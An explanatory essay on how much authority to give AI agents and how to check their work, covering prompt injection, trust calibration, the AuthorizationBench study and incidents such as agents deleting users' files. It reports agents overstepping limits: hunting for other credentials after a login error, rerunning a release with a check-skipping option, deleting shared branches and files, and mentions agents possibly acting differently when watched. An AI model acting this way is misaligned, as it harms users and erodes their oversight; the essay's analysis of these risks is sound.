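# Trusting AI agents to act for you: how much authority to give them and how to check what they do

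## What a user hands over to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal the user sets. While a language model without tools can only write replies, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, run a program or book a table, and it can keep working for hours after a one-sentence instruction. Individuals and companies now connect agents to their email, files, money and code. They have to decide how much the agent may do and how to check what it did.

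Both questions turn on some fairly dull mechanics, so a dull request will serve to explain them: "tidy my inbox".

### One request, step by step

The harness is the software around the model that passes it information, runs its actions and applies permissions. It adds other material to the user's request before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the user's standing preferences and some facts about the computer, followed by the words the user typed. A mail agent needs similar material, but the user sees only the words they typed.

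The model responds to this input with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which requests a single action. For an inbox, the first tool call is probably a search. Anthropic's *Gmail* listing for its Claude models includes tools for searching, labelling, marking as spam, creating filters, replying, forwarding and sending. The model doesn't access the mailbox directly. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model makes a request and the harness carries it out. Because the harness is ordinary software, its makers can program it to reject requests. The user may see a line on screen about a search in progress and a short explanation of why it is being done. In Codex, that explanation is a summary of the model's reasoning, and the full reasoning is sent encrypted.

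The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to choose what to do next. If the search finds four hundred messages, the model might label some, open one and archive the rest. The loop then repeats, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A determined user can follow along. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, saves every message, tool call and result to a plain text file, and the user can interrupt it at any point. But watching the agent work through four hundred messages takes time the user could have spent sorting them.

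A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost this way, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file. A user who began with "leave anything from my accountant alone" might never notice that the summary had omitted that instruction.

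Eventually the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message stating that it has archived 312 newsletters, labelled receipts and created two filters. This message is the completion report, the agent's own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. Control then returns to the user, who has to open the mailbox to see the work itself.

### Access and authority

Nobody mentioned filters, so the user may not have wanted the two that the agent created, which will keep sorting mail long after the agent has stopped. The agent had *access* to filters, meaning that its credentials and tools technically allowed it to create them. Whether it had *authority* to do so depends on what the user had permitted. Likewise, being able to delete mail does not give an agent permission to delete it. An action outside the authority the user granted is unauthorized even if it does no harm and the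 user likes the result.

Ordinary software sets exact limits on access. Google divides access to Gmail into "scopes", which an app must request and the user must approve. One scope lets an app only view messages and settings. Another lets it read, compose and send messages, but not permanently delete them without first moving them to the trash. Only the broadest scope allows immediate, permanent deletion, so an app without it cannot delete messages that way, whatever instructions it receives. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope their app needs.

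These lines are exact, but they are rarely where the user would put them. Google has no scope, for example, that covers every newsletter except one. So an agent usually has access to more than the user has authorized it to do, and something else has to limit it. When a user connects Claude to Gmail, Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email. *Use Google Workspace connectors*, from Anthropic, says that Claude by default still asks for approval before it sends, replies or forwards, although the owner of a business account can let members turn this step off. Claude therefore has access to send email from the start, but by default the user authorizes each message. Access also grows. Until August 2026, Android Authority reported, Claude could check and summarize a user's mail but could not respond to it. The same three-word instruction now goes to an agent that can do more. The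 gap between access and authority is even wider on a programmer's machine, where Claude Code can run any command that the user could.

Users mostly give agents authority in everyday language, which is vague. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compare two kinds of permission. A rule that allows an agent to read the files in one project folder needs no interpretation, so a machine can instantly check every file access against it. An instruction like "Fix this bug" can't be checked this way. Whether the fix justifies opening a system file that lists the computer's accounts depends on assumptions the user never stated. "Tidy" is just as vague, since it might mean archive, delete, unsubscribe or sort into folders, and two people sharing a desk could mean different things by it.

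Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not fully solve this problem, because the missing information is in the user's head. That seems right, though an agent can always ask. They cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74%. Writing down every permission in advance fails for a different reason, which is that new sub-goals come up partway through the job. Exact rules also handle meaning poorly. For example, a rule can identify all the temporary files in a folder, but not whether this particular user still needs them.

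### Text from strangers

An agent with access to an inbox reads everything in it, most of which other people wrote. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which it mistakes text planted in a page, file or message for instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a form of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. An email could do the same with a line in white type asking any assistant that reads it to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026)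 reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants.

The title of David C's article refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from everything it has received so far, including both the user's request and a stranger's email. Training can make a model favour the user's words, which makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem, and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

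Agents do resist prompt injection much better than they used to. Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from his agent by sending it email, and none of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often on the subject, took this as a sign that the AI labs' training works, but still would not recommend an agent for any job where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and typical, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. Even so, a serious attacker is not typical and can send more than 2,000 emails. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to ignore previous instructions, which makes them harder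 to recognize.

When an injection does work, the worst case is whatever the attacker could have done by using the agent's tools directly, as David C points out. The agent's access therefore limits the damage, regardless of how much authority the user gave it. The agent's ability to forward the invoices was enough, even though the user never permitted anyone to forward them.

### Trust and reliance

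Trusting someone means accepting that you are vulnerable to their actions, while expecting them to do right by you and having no control over whether they will. Relying on someone means letting them act. The two often go together, but not always. An employee whose company requires them to use an agent may rely on it while thoroughly distrusting it. Relying on an agent that can only apply labels takes hardly any trust, because the user gives up very little to it.

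In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on how people use automatic systems. They argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely. The person with the inbox is in roughly this position. They cannot inspect the model and have not read the tool calls, so their decision to let the agent run depends on believing that it can do the job and that it is trying to do the job they meant.

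Such beliefs can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance *misuse*, which leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its crew kept relying on an automatic navigation system that had lost its satellite signal. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who would not use the automatic controls. The remedy is *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the system is on the task in hand. In automated driving, too much trust makes the car unsafe, while too little leads the driver to keep the wheel even where the automation would have driven better (Kraus et al., 2019, *The more you know*). A user who trusts an inbox agent too little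 rereads every archived newsletter, while one who trusts it too much may not discover until April that it also archived the tax letter.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI assistant when a task is riskier. In the study, 73 students did sixteen small jobs in a web application, and fifty of the students had an AI assistant. The researchers expected less use of the assistant for riskier operations but found no significant link. Students sent an average of 0.386 chat messages per deletion task and 0.250 per update task, and about half the variation in use came from differences between students. The researchers treat the result as inconclusive because message counts don't show whether students used the assistant carefully. The students may also have worried less about deleting records because the website was only a test site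 and wasn't theirs.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automatic system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. In one aviation experiment, pilots received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would never do so on such an alert. People also watch a system less closely the longer it performs well. Repeated requests for permission reduce their attention too, a problem known as approval fatigue.

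*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest, which is hours of tiring monitoring and a rare, crucial intervention. Because people stop practising the skills they need to intervene, they need more training than before, although everyone had expected them to need less. For example, someone who has not sorted their own mail for six months will find it harder to notice that a filter has been hiding invoices.

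### The price of checking

The problems of delegation are older than computers. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu recalls from the theory of organizations that people delegate because their attention, expertise and information are limited. In return, they lose some direct control to somebody who knows more about the work than they do. Checking the work is the obvious way to regain control, but the user delegated to save effort, and checking everything uses up the effort saved.

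The students whom Dizon and colleagues told to rely on the assistant made 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for students without one. But they were not significantly faster, taking 46.6 seconds compared with 48.2. These times included phrasing the request, waiting for the answer and checking the outcome, which may have used up the time saved by clicking less. The tasks took under a minute, and longer tasks leave more room for a gain.

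If each of the four hundred messages takes ten seconds to judge, sorting them by hand takes a little over an hour, and so does checking all of the agent's choices. Checking a random sample of twenty takes about three minutes. But if the agent has misfiled a single tax letter, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

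## Intent and capability as separate grounds for trust

An agent that wrongly archives a user's tax letter may have mistaken it for a newsletter. Or it may have recognized the letter and archived it anyway to make the inbox look tidier, although the user had told it to leave the accountant's mail alone. The letter is lost either way, but an agent better at reading mail would have avoided only the first error.

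Management researchers distinguished intent from capability in people long before AI agents became a concern. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* means the skills to do well in a particular domain, so a good tax adviser may be a poor travel agent. *Benevolence* is how much someone wants to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any personal gain. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. Mayer and his co-authors argue that the three can vary independently.

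Ability corresponds to an agent's *capability*, meaning how reliably it can do a task correctly when it tries. Benevolence and integrity both belong to its *intent*, meaning what its behaviour aims at, including whether it respects the user's limits. An agent can have these qualities without an inner life. It has enough benevolence and integrity for delegation if its actions serve the user's goal and it keeps to the user's limits even when they slow it down.

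With older machines, questions about intent were questions about the designers. An autopilot steers towards the heading the crew sets, in the way its designers decided. An agent chooses its own sub-goals to reach the user's goal, so the user has to ask what the agent itself is likely to aim at when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Whether a failure comes from intent or capability affects what the user should do about it. Help with arithmetic can help an accountant who can't add, but it won't stop one who pays bills the client told her to leave alone, and it might let her pay more of them.

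### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model approves an agent's actions. It gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: an honest mistake, overeagerness, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The deletion command listed three project folders and ended with "~/", which is shorthand for the user's home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covered a similar accident in August 2026, in which an agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Both were failures of capability, so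 an instruction to leave the home directory alone would probably have changed little, because neither agent had recognized that it was deleting one. A more capable model would help, as would listing the affected files before deleting them, and keeping a backup in case both measures fail.

An overeager agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, an agent tried to release some software, failed an automatic check, and ran the command again with an option that skips the check. Both actions took some skill, and a less capable agent might have stopped at the error message. The agents failed on intent, specifically the part that Mayer and his co-authors call integrity.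 The user can state the limit, tell the agent to stop and ask when something blocks it, or remove the spare credentials. Switching to a more capable model won't fix the problem by itself and may give the agent more ways around the obstacle.

Prompt injection is harder to classify as a failure of intent or of capability. When an agent follows instructions planted in a stranger's text, it serves the attacker, so its intent is wrong for as long as the injection lasts. But the cause is a weakness in capability, because the agent could not tell whose words counted as instructions. A loyal human assistant who pays a forged invoice has the same problem, and more loyalty would not fix it. Better training helps, and so does keeping strangers' messages away from any agent that can do serious damage.

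A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, which is a failure of benevolence. This is the worst case for a user because clearer instructions don't help an agent that isn't trying to follow them, more capability makes it more dangerous, and the user can't take its explanations at face value. The user then has to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent's goal is, and on evidence from people who have studied the model. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't currently see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for the problem. That is some reassurance, but it comes from the maker of the product, and incident logs are unlikely to reveal a model that hides what it is doing.

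Anthropic points out that blocking the action works in all four cases, so nobody has to know why the agent attempted it in order to prevent the damage. The reason matters afterwards, when the user is deciding whether to give the agent the same job again.

### Helpful and out of bounds

The four causes are harder to tell apart in real incidents than in theory. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted instruction and, in the same passage, counts it as overeagerness.

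Both descriptions could be right. If the agent was sure that "old branches" included the shared ones, it misunderstood the request, which is a failure of capability. If it saw two possible readings and deleted the branches anyway, it put finishing the job ahead of the user's right to decide, which is a failure of intent. In another incident, the user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a cluster of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It might well have chosen the right job, but it was wrong to guess when the job could have belonged to a colleague.

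An agent needs both capability and good intent to know when to ask the user. It needs the skill to notice that it is unsure, and it has to treat the user's decision as worth an interruption.

The older three-part scheme handles overeagerness better than a simple contrast between good and bad intent because it separates benevolence from integrity. An overeager agent has plenty of benevolence but too little integrity, so it does things the user has ruled out in order to help them. A user who asks only whether the agent is on their side will correctly decide that it is, then wrongly conclude that it will respect their limits.

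### AuthorizationBench

Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks at once and finds that only promotions are gone. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with this story because most safety tests look for harm and would pass Emily's agent, which caused none.

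The AuthorizationBench benchmark measures whether agents stay within their authority, regardless of harm. Each task has an *authorization contract* with three parts: the user's instruction, a set of completion criteria (meeting any one of them counts as finishing the job), and a list of specific actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks for the cause of a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It completed the task but also acted without authority. The benchmark scores task completion and unauthorized actions separately, so its results can separate what an agent is able to do from what it holds back from doing.

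The contracts come from 44 documented cases in which real agents overstepped. The researchers collected these cases from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then produced 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The tasks range from travel and shopping to healthcare and law.

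Every task includes one of fourteen kinds of pressure to overstep. Two are malicious: a planted command, and a forged policy or approval. The other twelve arise in ordinary work. For example, an instruction may be vague about where to stop, an expired instruction may still seem to apply, or an urgent item may lie just outside the job. The permitted route may take more steps than the forbidden one, or someone without authority may make the forbidden action sound reasonable.

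The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation services and invented records. The unauthorized action was technically possible, but there was always a permitted way to finish the task. Another model played the user and spoke only when the agent contacted it. It answered questions and refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the logs, and its judgments about authorization matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

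One of the three disagreements shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. A user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, but the model treated them as useful context.

Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in the same harness. Skill at the tasks did not predict restraint, as the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, almost exactly as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but overstepped more than either. An agent can also overstep and still fail to complete the task. When a user asked for a target figure from the agent's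 own workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside it, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before finishing.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more (13.9%, down from 17.0%), while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, up from 16.2%). Turning up the reasoning setting to make an agent more obedient may therefore have the opposite effect.

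Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious or ordinary. Most surprisingly, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%), and all four models showed this pattern. Training against injection may be part of the reason, since it teaches models to recognize tricks such as a command hidden in an email, while an inconvenient rule involves no trick. A user who worries only about attackers overlooks the more frequent problem, though a successful injection can still do more damage.

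The prospect of harm also did little to deter the agents. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm, the agents took that action 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% of the time when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A sandbox shows what an agent will do when nothing stops it, and it lets researchers put every agent in exactly the same position, but it can't show how often that position arises in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. That holds for tasks like those in the benchmark, each of which the researchers built around a known way of going wrong. Most requests to sort receipts contain no such trap, so the everyday rate is probably lower, though this benchmark can't measure it. The benchmark could also have undercounted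 violations, because the judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the results offer little evidence about an agent that works all afternoon.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This association doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask. The kind of task could explain both the asking and the restraint, since a vague instruction is more likely to prompt a question than a handy shortcut is.

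Timing is another problem, because in 214 of the 313 unauthorized runs that included a question to the user, the agent first asked after it had already overstepped, too late to prevent it. The simulated user also always replied and never approved a bad idea in a hurry, and most people are not that reliable. An experiment that required randomly chosen agents to ask would settle whether asking helps. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users must come before any causal claim.

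### William Baude's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of class notes and went to lunch. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, he returned to a message from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for his current course and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude asked whether Baude could recover the files through Dropbox or whether it should try, and Baude recovered them all.

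The page numbers were still wrong. *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, adds that Claude had found only one incorrect reference, between pages 484 and 485, and had not finished the edits.

Baude's request for new page numbers gave the agent no authority to delete a syllabus. The agent also clearly failed at the renumbering itself, which was a failure of capability. It is less certain what caused the deletion, and so whether that was a failure of intent or of capability. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the public still doesn't know which model Baude used or how it reached his files. A misread instruction, a bug in the file tools and overly broad permissions all remain possible.

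The deleted files suggest an honest mistake more than overeagerness. An overeager agent might have thrown out some old notes as a favour because it thought they were clutter, but it probably wouldn't have done the same to a document with "Fall 2026 FINAL" in its name. Perhaps a clean-up command matched more files than the agent expected, much like the stray "~/" on the Mac. This is an inference from a filename, and the log of tool calls could show that it is wrong.

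The agent's own account is weaker evidence of its intent than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude as telling Baude that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness", which would make the deletion a mistake. But a model writes its explanation after the event, and a contrite reply to an angry user is likely whatever the cause was. The word "rogue" in the headline suggests bad intent, but nothing Baude has made public supports that.

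Claude's next actions are better evidence of its intent. It reported the deletion before Baude had noticed, which an agent bent on concealment would not do. Baude would soon have missed his syllabus anyway, so Claude had little to lose by admitting it, but the report still counts in favour of its intent. Claude also asked before trying to restore the files. It had not asked before deleting them, but if the deletion was a mistake, it didn't know there was anything to ask about. An instruction to check with Baude before deleting anything important might therefore not have prevented the deletion.

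He could have protected himself from either kind of failure by giving the agent a copy of the old notes and no access to the syllabus. What he should do next depends on which kind it was. After an honest mistake, he could reasonably give the same agent another copy and let it try again. If he learned from the log that it had knowingly deleted files to tidy up, he would have a reason to distrust it with quite different work, including work it does well.

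### What a clean record supports

Suppose instead that the agent had renumbered fifty sets of notes without losing a page. Most people would trust it with the fifty-first, and they would have good grounds for trusting its capability. Each set tested the same skill, and Baude could have opened the notes to check the numbers.

Even then, the record covers only work of the same kind. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) retells a developer's account of giving Claude Code eleven recovery tasks, the first ten of which went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files, although the developer had told it to leave the originals alone. Cross cautions that nobody has independently verified the story.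 If it is accurate, the first ten tasks were evidence of the agent's skill, but only at jobs that didn't involve such pointers.

A clean record is much weaker evidence of an agent's intent than of its capability. The user wants to know what the agent will do when the goal and a limit conflict, and in most tasks they don't. Suppose one agent always respects the user's limits and another ignores them whenever they get in the way. If both handle a hundred inboxes in which no limit gets in the way, their records will be identical, and more inboxes of the same kind won't help the user tell them apart.

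People also tend to call an agent's record clean when nothing bad happened. More than a third of the unauthorized runs in AuthorizationBench came from tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm. Emily noticed only because she looked in the mailbox straight away. If a user checks results but never actions, an agent could build up a long record that looks clean but includes dozens of small oversteps.

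Supervision also makes an agent's record harder to use as evidence of its intent. While the user approves each action, the record is clean partly because of the user's refusals, and it doesn't cover how the agent acts once the approvals stop. An agent might also behave differently when it detects that somebody is watching, so a perfect record under supervision might not continue without it. Evidence of capability doesn't really have this problem, because an agent can hide a skill but can't keep displaying one it lacks. An agent that correctly sorted four hundred messages was able to sort them, but if it never deleted one the user wanted to keep, that might be because it respects the user's wishes or only because nothing ever prompted it to.

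People can't inspect each other's motives either, yet they manage to decide whom to trust. Mayer and his co-authors thought that we judge integrity partly from whether someone's past actions are consistent and whether their deeds match their words. We learn about a colleague's motives mostly from awkward moments, such as when a deadline makes cutting a corner attractive or when they make a mistake that nobody else would have found. Conduct under pressure is evidence of intent because agents with different aims start to act differently then.

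Users can check an agent's history for times when overstepping would have made its job easier. They can see whether it reported a failed login or looked for another password, and whether it kept to the permitted route when that route was slow. A user can also run a small trial by putting a folder off limits and then setting a job that would go faster with it. One such run is better evidence of intent than a month of easy tasks. Small lapses deserve attention too. Agents overstepped about as often when harm would follow as when it would not, so two unwanted mail filters may be a warning about actions that matter more. However, these are averages over many agents and tasks, and they don't establish that the agents that add unwanted filters are the same ones that will send invoices without permission.

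Another result from Zhang and colleagues both supports and limits the reply. They ran thirty of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, which gave 720 agent-task pairs. In 24.3% of the pairs, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of about 19%, the figure would have been about 47%. A given agent must therefore have overstepped repeatedly in some situations and rarely in others. Its conduct under one kind of pressure is a fair guide to how it will handle the same pressure again, but a much poorer guide to how it will handle a pressure it hasn't met.

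The reply works best against overeagerness, because an overeager agent has no reason to hide what it does, and anyone who reads the log of its ordinary work can see its lapses. It works worst against a misaligned agent that can recognize a trial, since users then have to depend on laboratory tests of intent that they can't run themselves. Even when an agent hides nothing, what a user learns about it in one app may not hold in another that runs the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

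## How much authority is reasonable for a task

Most people decide what to let an agent do by intuition, so they might let it archive newsletters but not pay invoices. That intuition usually combines a guess about how likely the agent is to make a mistake with a guess about how much harm the mistake would do. With even rough numbers for both, you can work out how reliable an agent has to be for a particular job and whether a check is worthwhile.

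### The expected value of delegating

Suppose an agent gets a job wrong with probability *p*, whether the cause is its capability or its intent. If the job goes right, the user gains a benefit *B*, which is mostly time saved. If it goes wrong, the user suffers a loss *L*. On average, delegating the job without any check is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

so it pays whenever (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*.

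Suppose an agent gets 2% of jobs wrong, and a job done properly is worth $10. If an error costs $50, perhaps because the agent books the wrong night at a hotel, the average value of a job is $9.80 minus $1, or $8.80, so the user should let the agent work unchecked. If an error costs $5,000, perhaps because the agent pays the wrong account, the average value is $9.80 minus $100, or −$90.20. The user would be foolish to give the agent this job unchecked, even though it is just as reliable.

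Rearranging the formula gives the highest error rate the user can accept, *B*/(*B* + *L*). The user would still break even if the hotel agent got one booking in six wrong, but the payments agent could get only about one payment in 500 wrong.

A check changes the sum. If it costs *C* each time and catches a share *d* of the errors before they do harm, delegating is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *C*

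If a check on the $5,000 job takes $2 of the user's time and catches 90% of errors, the average value is $9.80 − $10 − $2, or −$2.20, so the user still loses money on average. A check that catches 98% raises the value to $5.80. The break-even point is just over 92%, and people who approve an agent's actions in a hurry may fall far below it. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the user would lose an average of $78.60 per job.

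The same 90% check would be a waste on the hotel booking, because it would cost $2 and prevent 90 cents of loss on average. A check is worth making only when *pdL* is greater than *C*, so checking everything equally is rarely sensible. It may also be easier to shrink the loss than to improve the check. If a backup or a right to cancel turns a $5,000 error into a $50 one, the job is worth $8.80 again with no check.

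Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) argued that an automated agent should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. Suppose a question costs the user $2 of attention and always gets the right answer. With $50 at risk, the agent should act without asking if its chance of being wrong is below 4%, because asking would cost more than the errors it prevented. Between 4% and 80%, it should ask. Above 80%, it should leave the job alone, because success is too unlikely to justify the question. With $5,000 at risk, it should start asking at 0.04%.

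### Where the formula is too simple

The formula uses a single loss, *L*, but real errors vary in cost. If 99 of an agent's errors cost $1 each and the hundredth costs $5,000, the average is about $51, but a user who pictures the typical error will set *L* at $1. The average can also mislead someone who takes the risk only once or can't afford to lose. A company that makes thousands of payments can absorb an occasional $5,000 mistake, but a person with $6,000 in the bank needs a larger margin than the formula gives.

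It also assumes that the check never blocks good work. If the 98% check wrongly blocked one good payment in twenty, its value would fall from $5.80 to $5.31. That loss is tolerable, but users who see many false alarms may stop reading them, which would also lower *d*.

The error rate sometimes depends on the stakes. An attacker who plants instructions in an email will target an invoice payment rather than a newsletter, so prompt injection makes errors more likely where the potential loss is high. Some of the loss may also fall on other people. If an agent could send a client's medical details to the wrong address, a user who considers only their own inconvenience will give it too much authority.

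Comparing an agent's value with zero understates how useful the agent is, because people make mistakes too. A person who misdirects one payment in a hundred loses $50 per payment on average. An agent with a 2% error rate would be worse than that person for this job, but one with a 0.5% error rate would be better, even though the formula gives it a negative value.

The formula's most awkward simplification is that it treats *p* as known. A user has to estimate *p* from the length of the job, the agent's past work and any published measurements.

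### How risk builds up over a long job

An agent that works for an afternoon may take hundreds of actions. If each has an independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that errs in 0.1% of its actions has about a 39% chance of at least one error in 500. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to err about once in 10,000 actions.

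Errors aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped repeatedly in some situations and rarely in others. Mistakes of skill probably cluster too, because an agent that misreads a folder early will keep acting on that misreading. Clustering makes an error-free job more likely than the formula implies. But the average stays at half an error per 500 actions, so the jobs that do go wrong contain more errors.

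Most actions can't do much damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 500-action job would include four irreversible actions, and with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting any of them wrong would be about 0.4%. At $2 per check, checking those four would cost $8, compared with $1,000 for all 500.

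That is a strong argument for giving an agent wide authority over actions the user can undo and very little over the rest. But it depends on sorting the actions correctly, and the 0.8% figure is less reliable than it looks because Claude judged each call by itself and the researchers couldn't reconstruct how the calls fitted together. For example, archiving one message is easy to undo, but archiving four hundred can be undone only if somebody notices the mistake and can still tell which ones belonged in the inbox.

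### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent has done 300 comparable jobs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 clean jobs would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%, and a higher rate would make that record even less likely. Statisticians have a shortcut for this estimate called the rule of three, which is that after *n* trials without a failure, the rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

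A user can work out from this how long a trial should last. The hotel agent breaks even at one error in six, and 17 bookings without an error are enough to show that it does at least that well. The payments agent needs an error rate below one in 500, which takes about 1,500 error-free payments to establish. At one payment a day, that would take four years, and its maker will have replaced the model several times by then. A single failure in 300 jobs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, so a user needn't abandon an agent over one minor mistake, but should work out what caused it.

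Like any clean record, these bounds apply only to jobs similar to those whose results somebody checked. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent intends than of what it can do.

Few private users will ever run 1,500 trials, so they borrow other people's. The best-known measurement they might borrow is easy to misread.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that agents can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the "time horizon" of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. This figure doesn't show that an agent can safely work unattended for 27 hours.

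METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how these estimates are made. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, so they are not evidence that an agent can work for that long. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

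At the horizon, *p* is one half, so delegating without a check is worthwhile only if a failure would do less harm than a success would do good. Much programming meets that condition, because a failed attempt means a program that doesn't run and a few dollars of wasted computing, but few people would accept a 50% chance of failure on a tax return.

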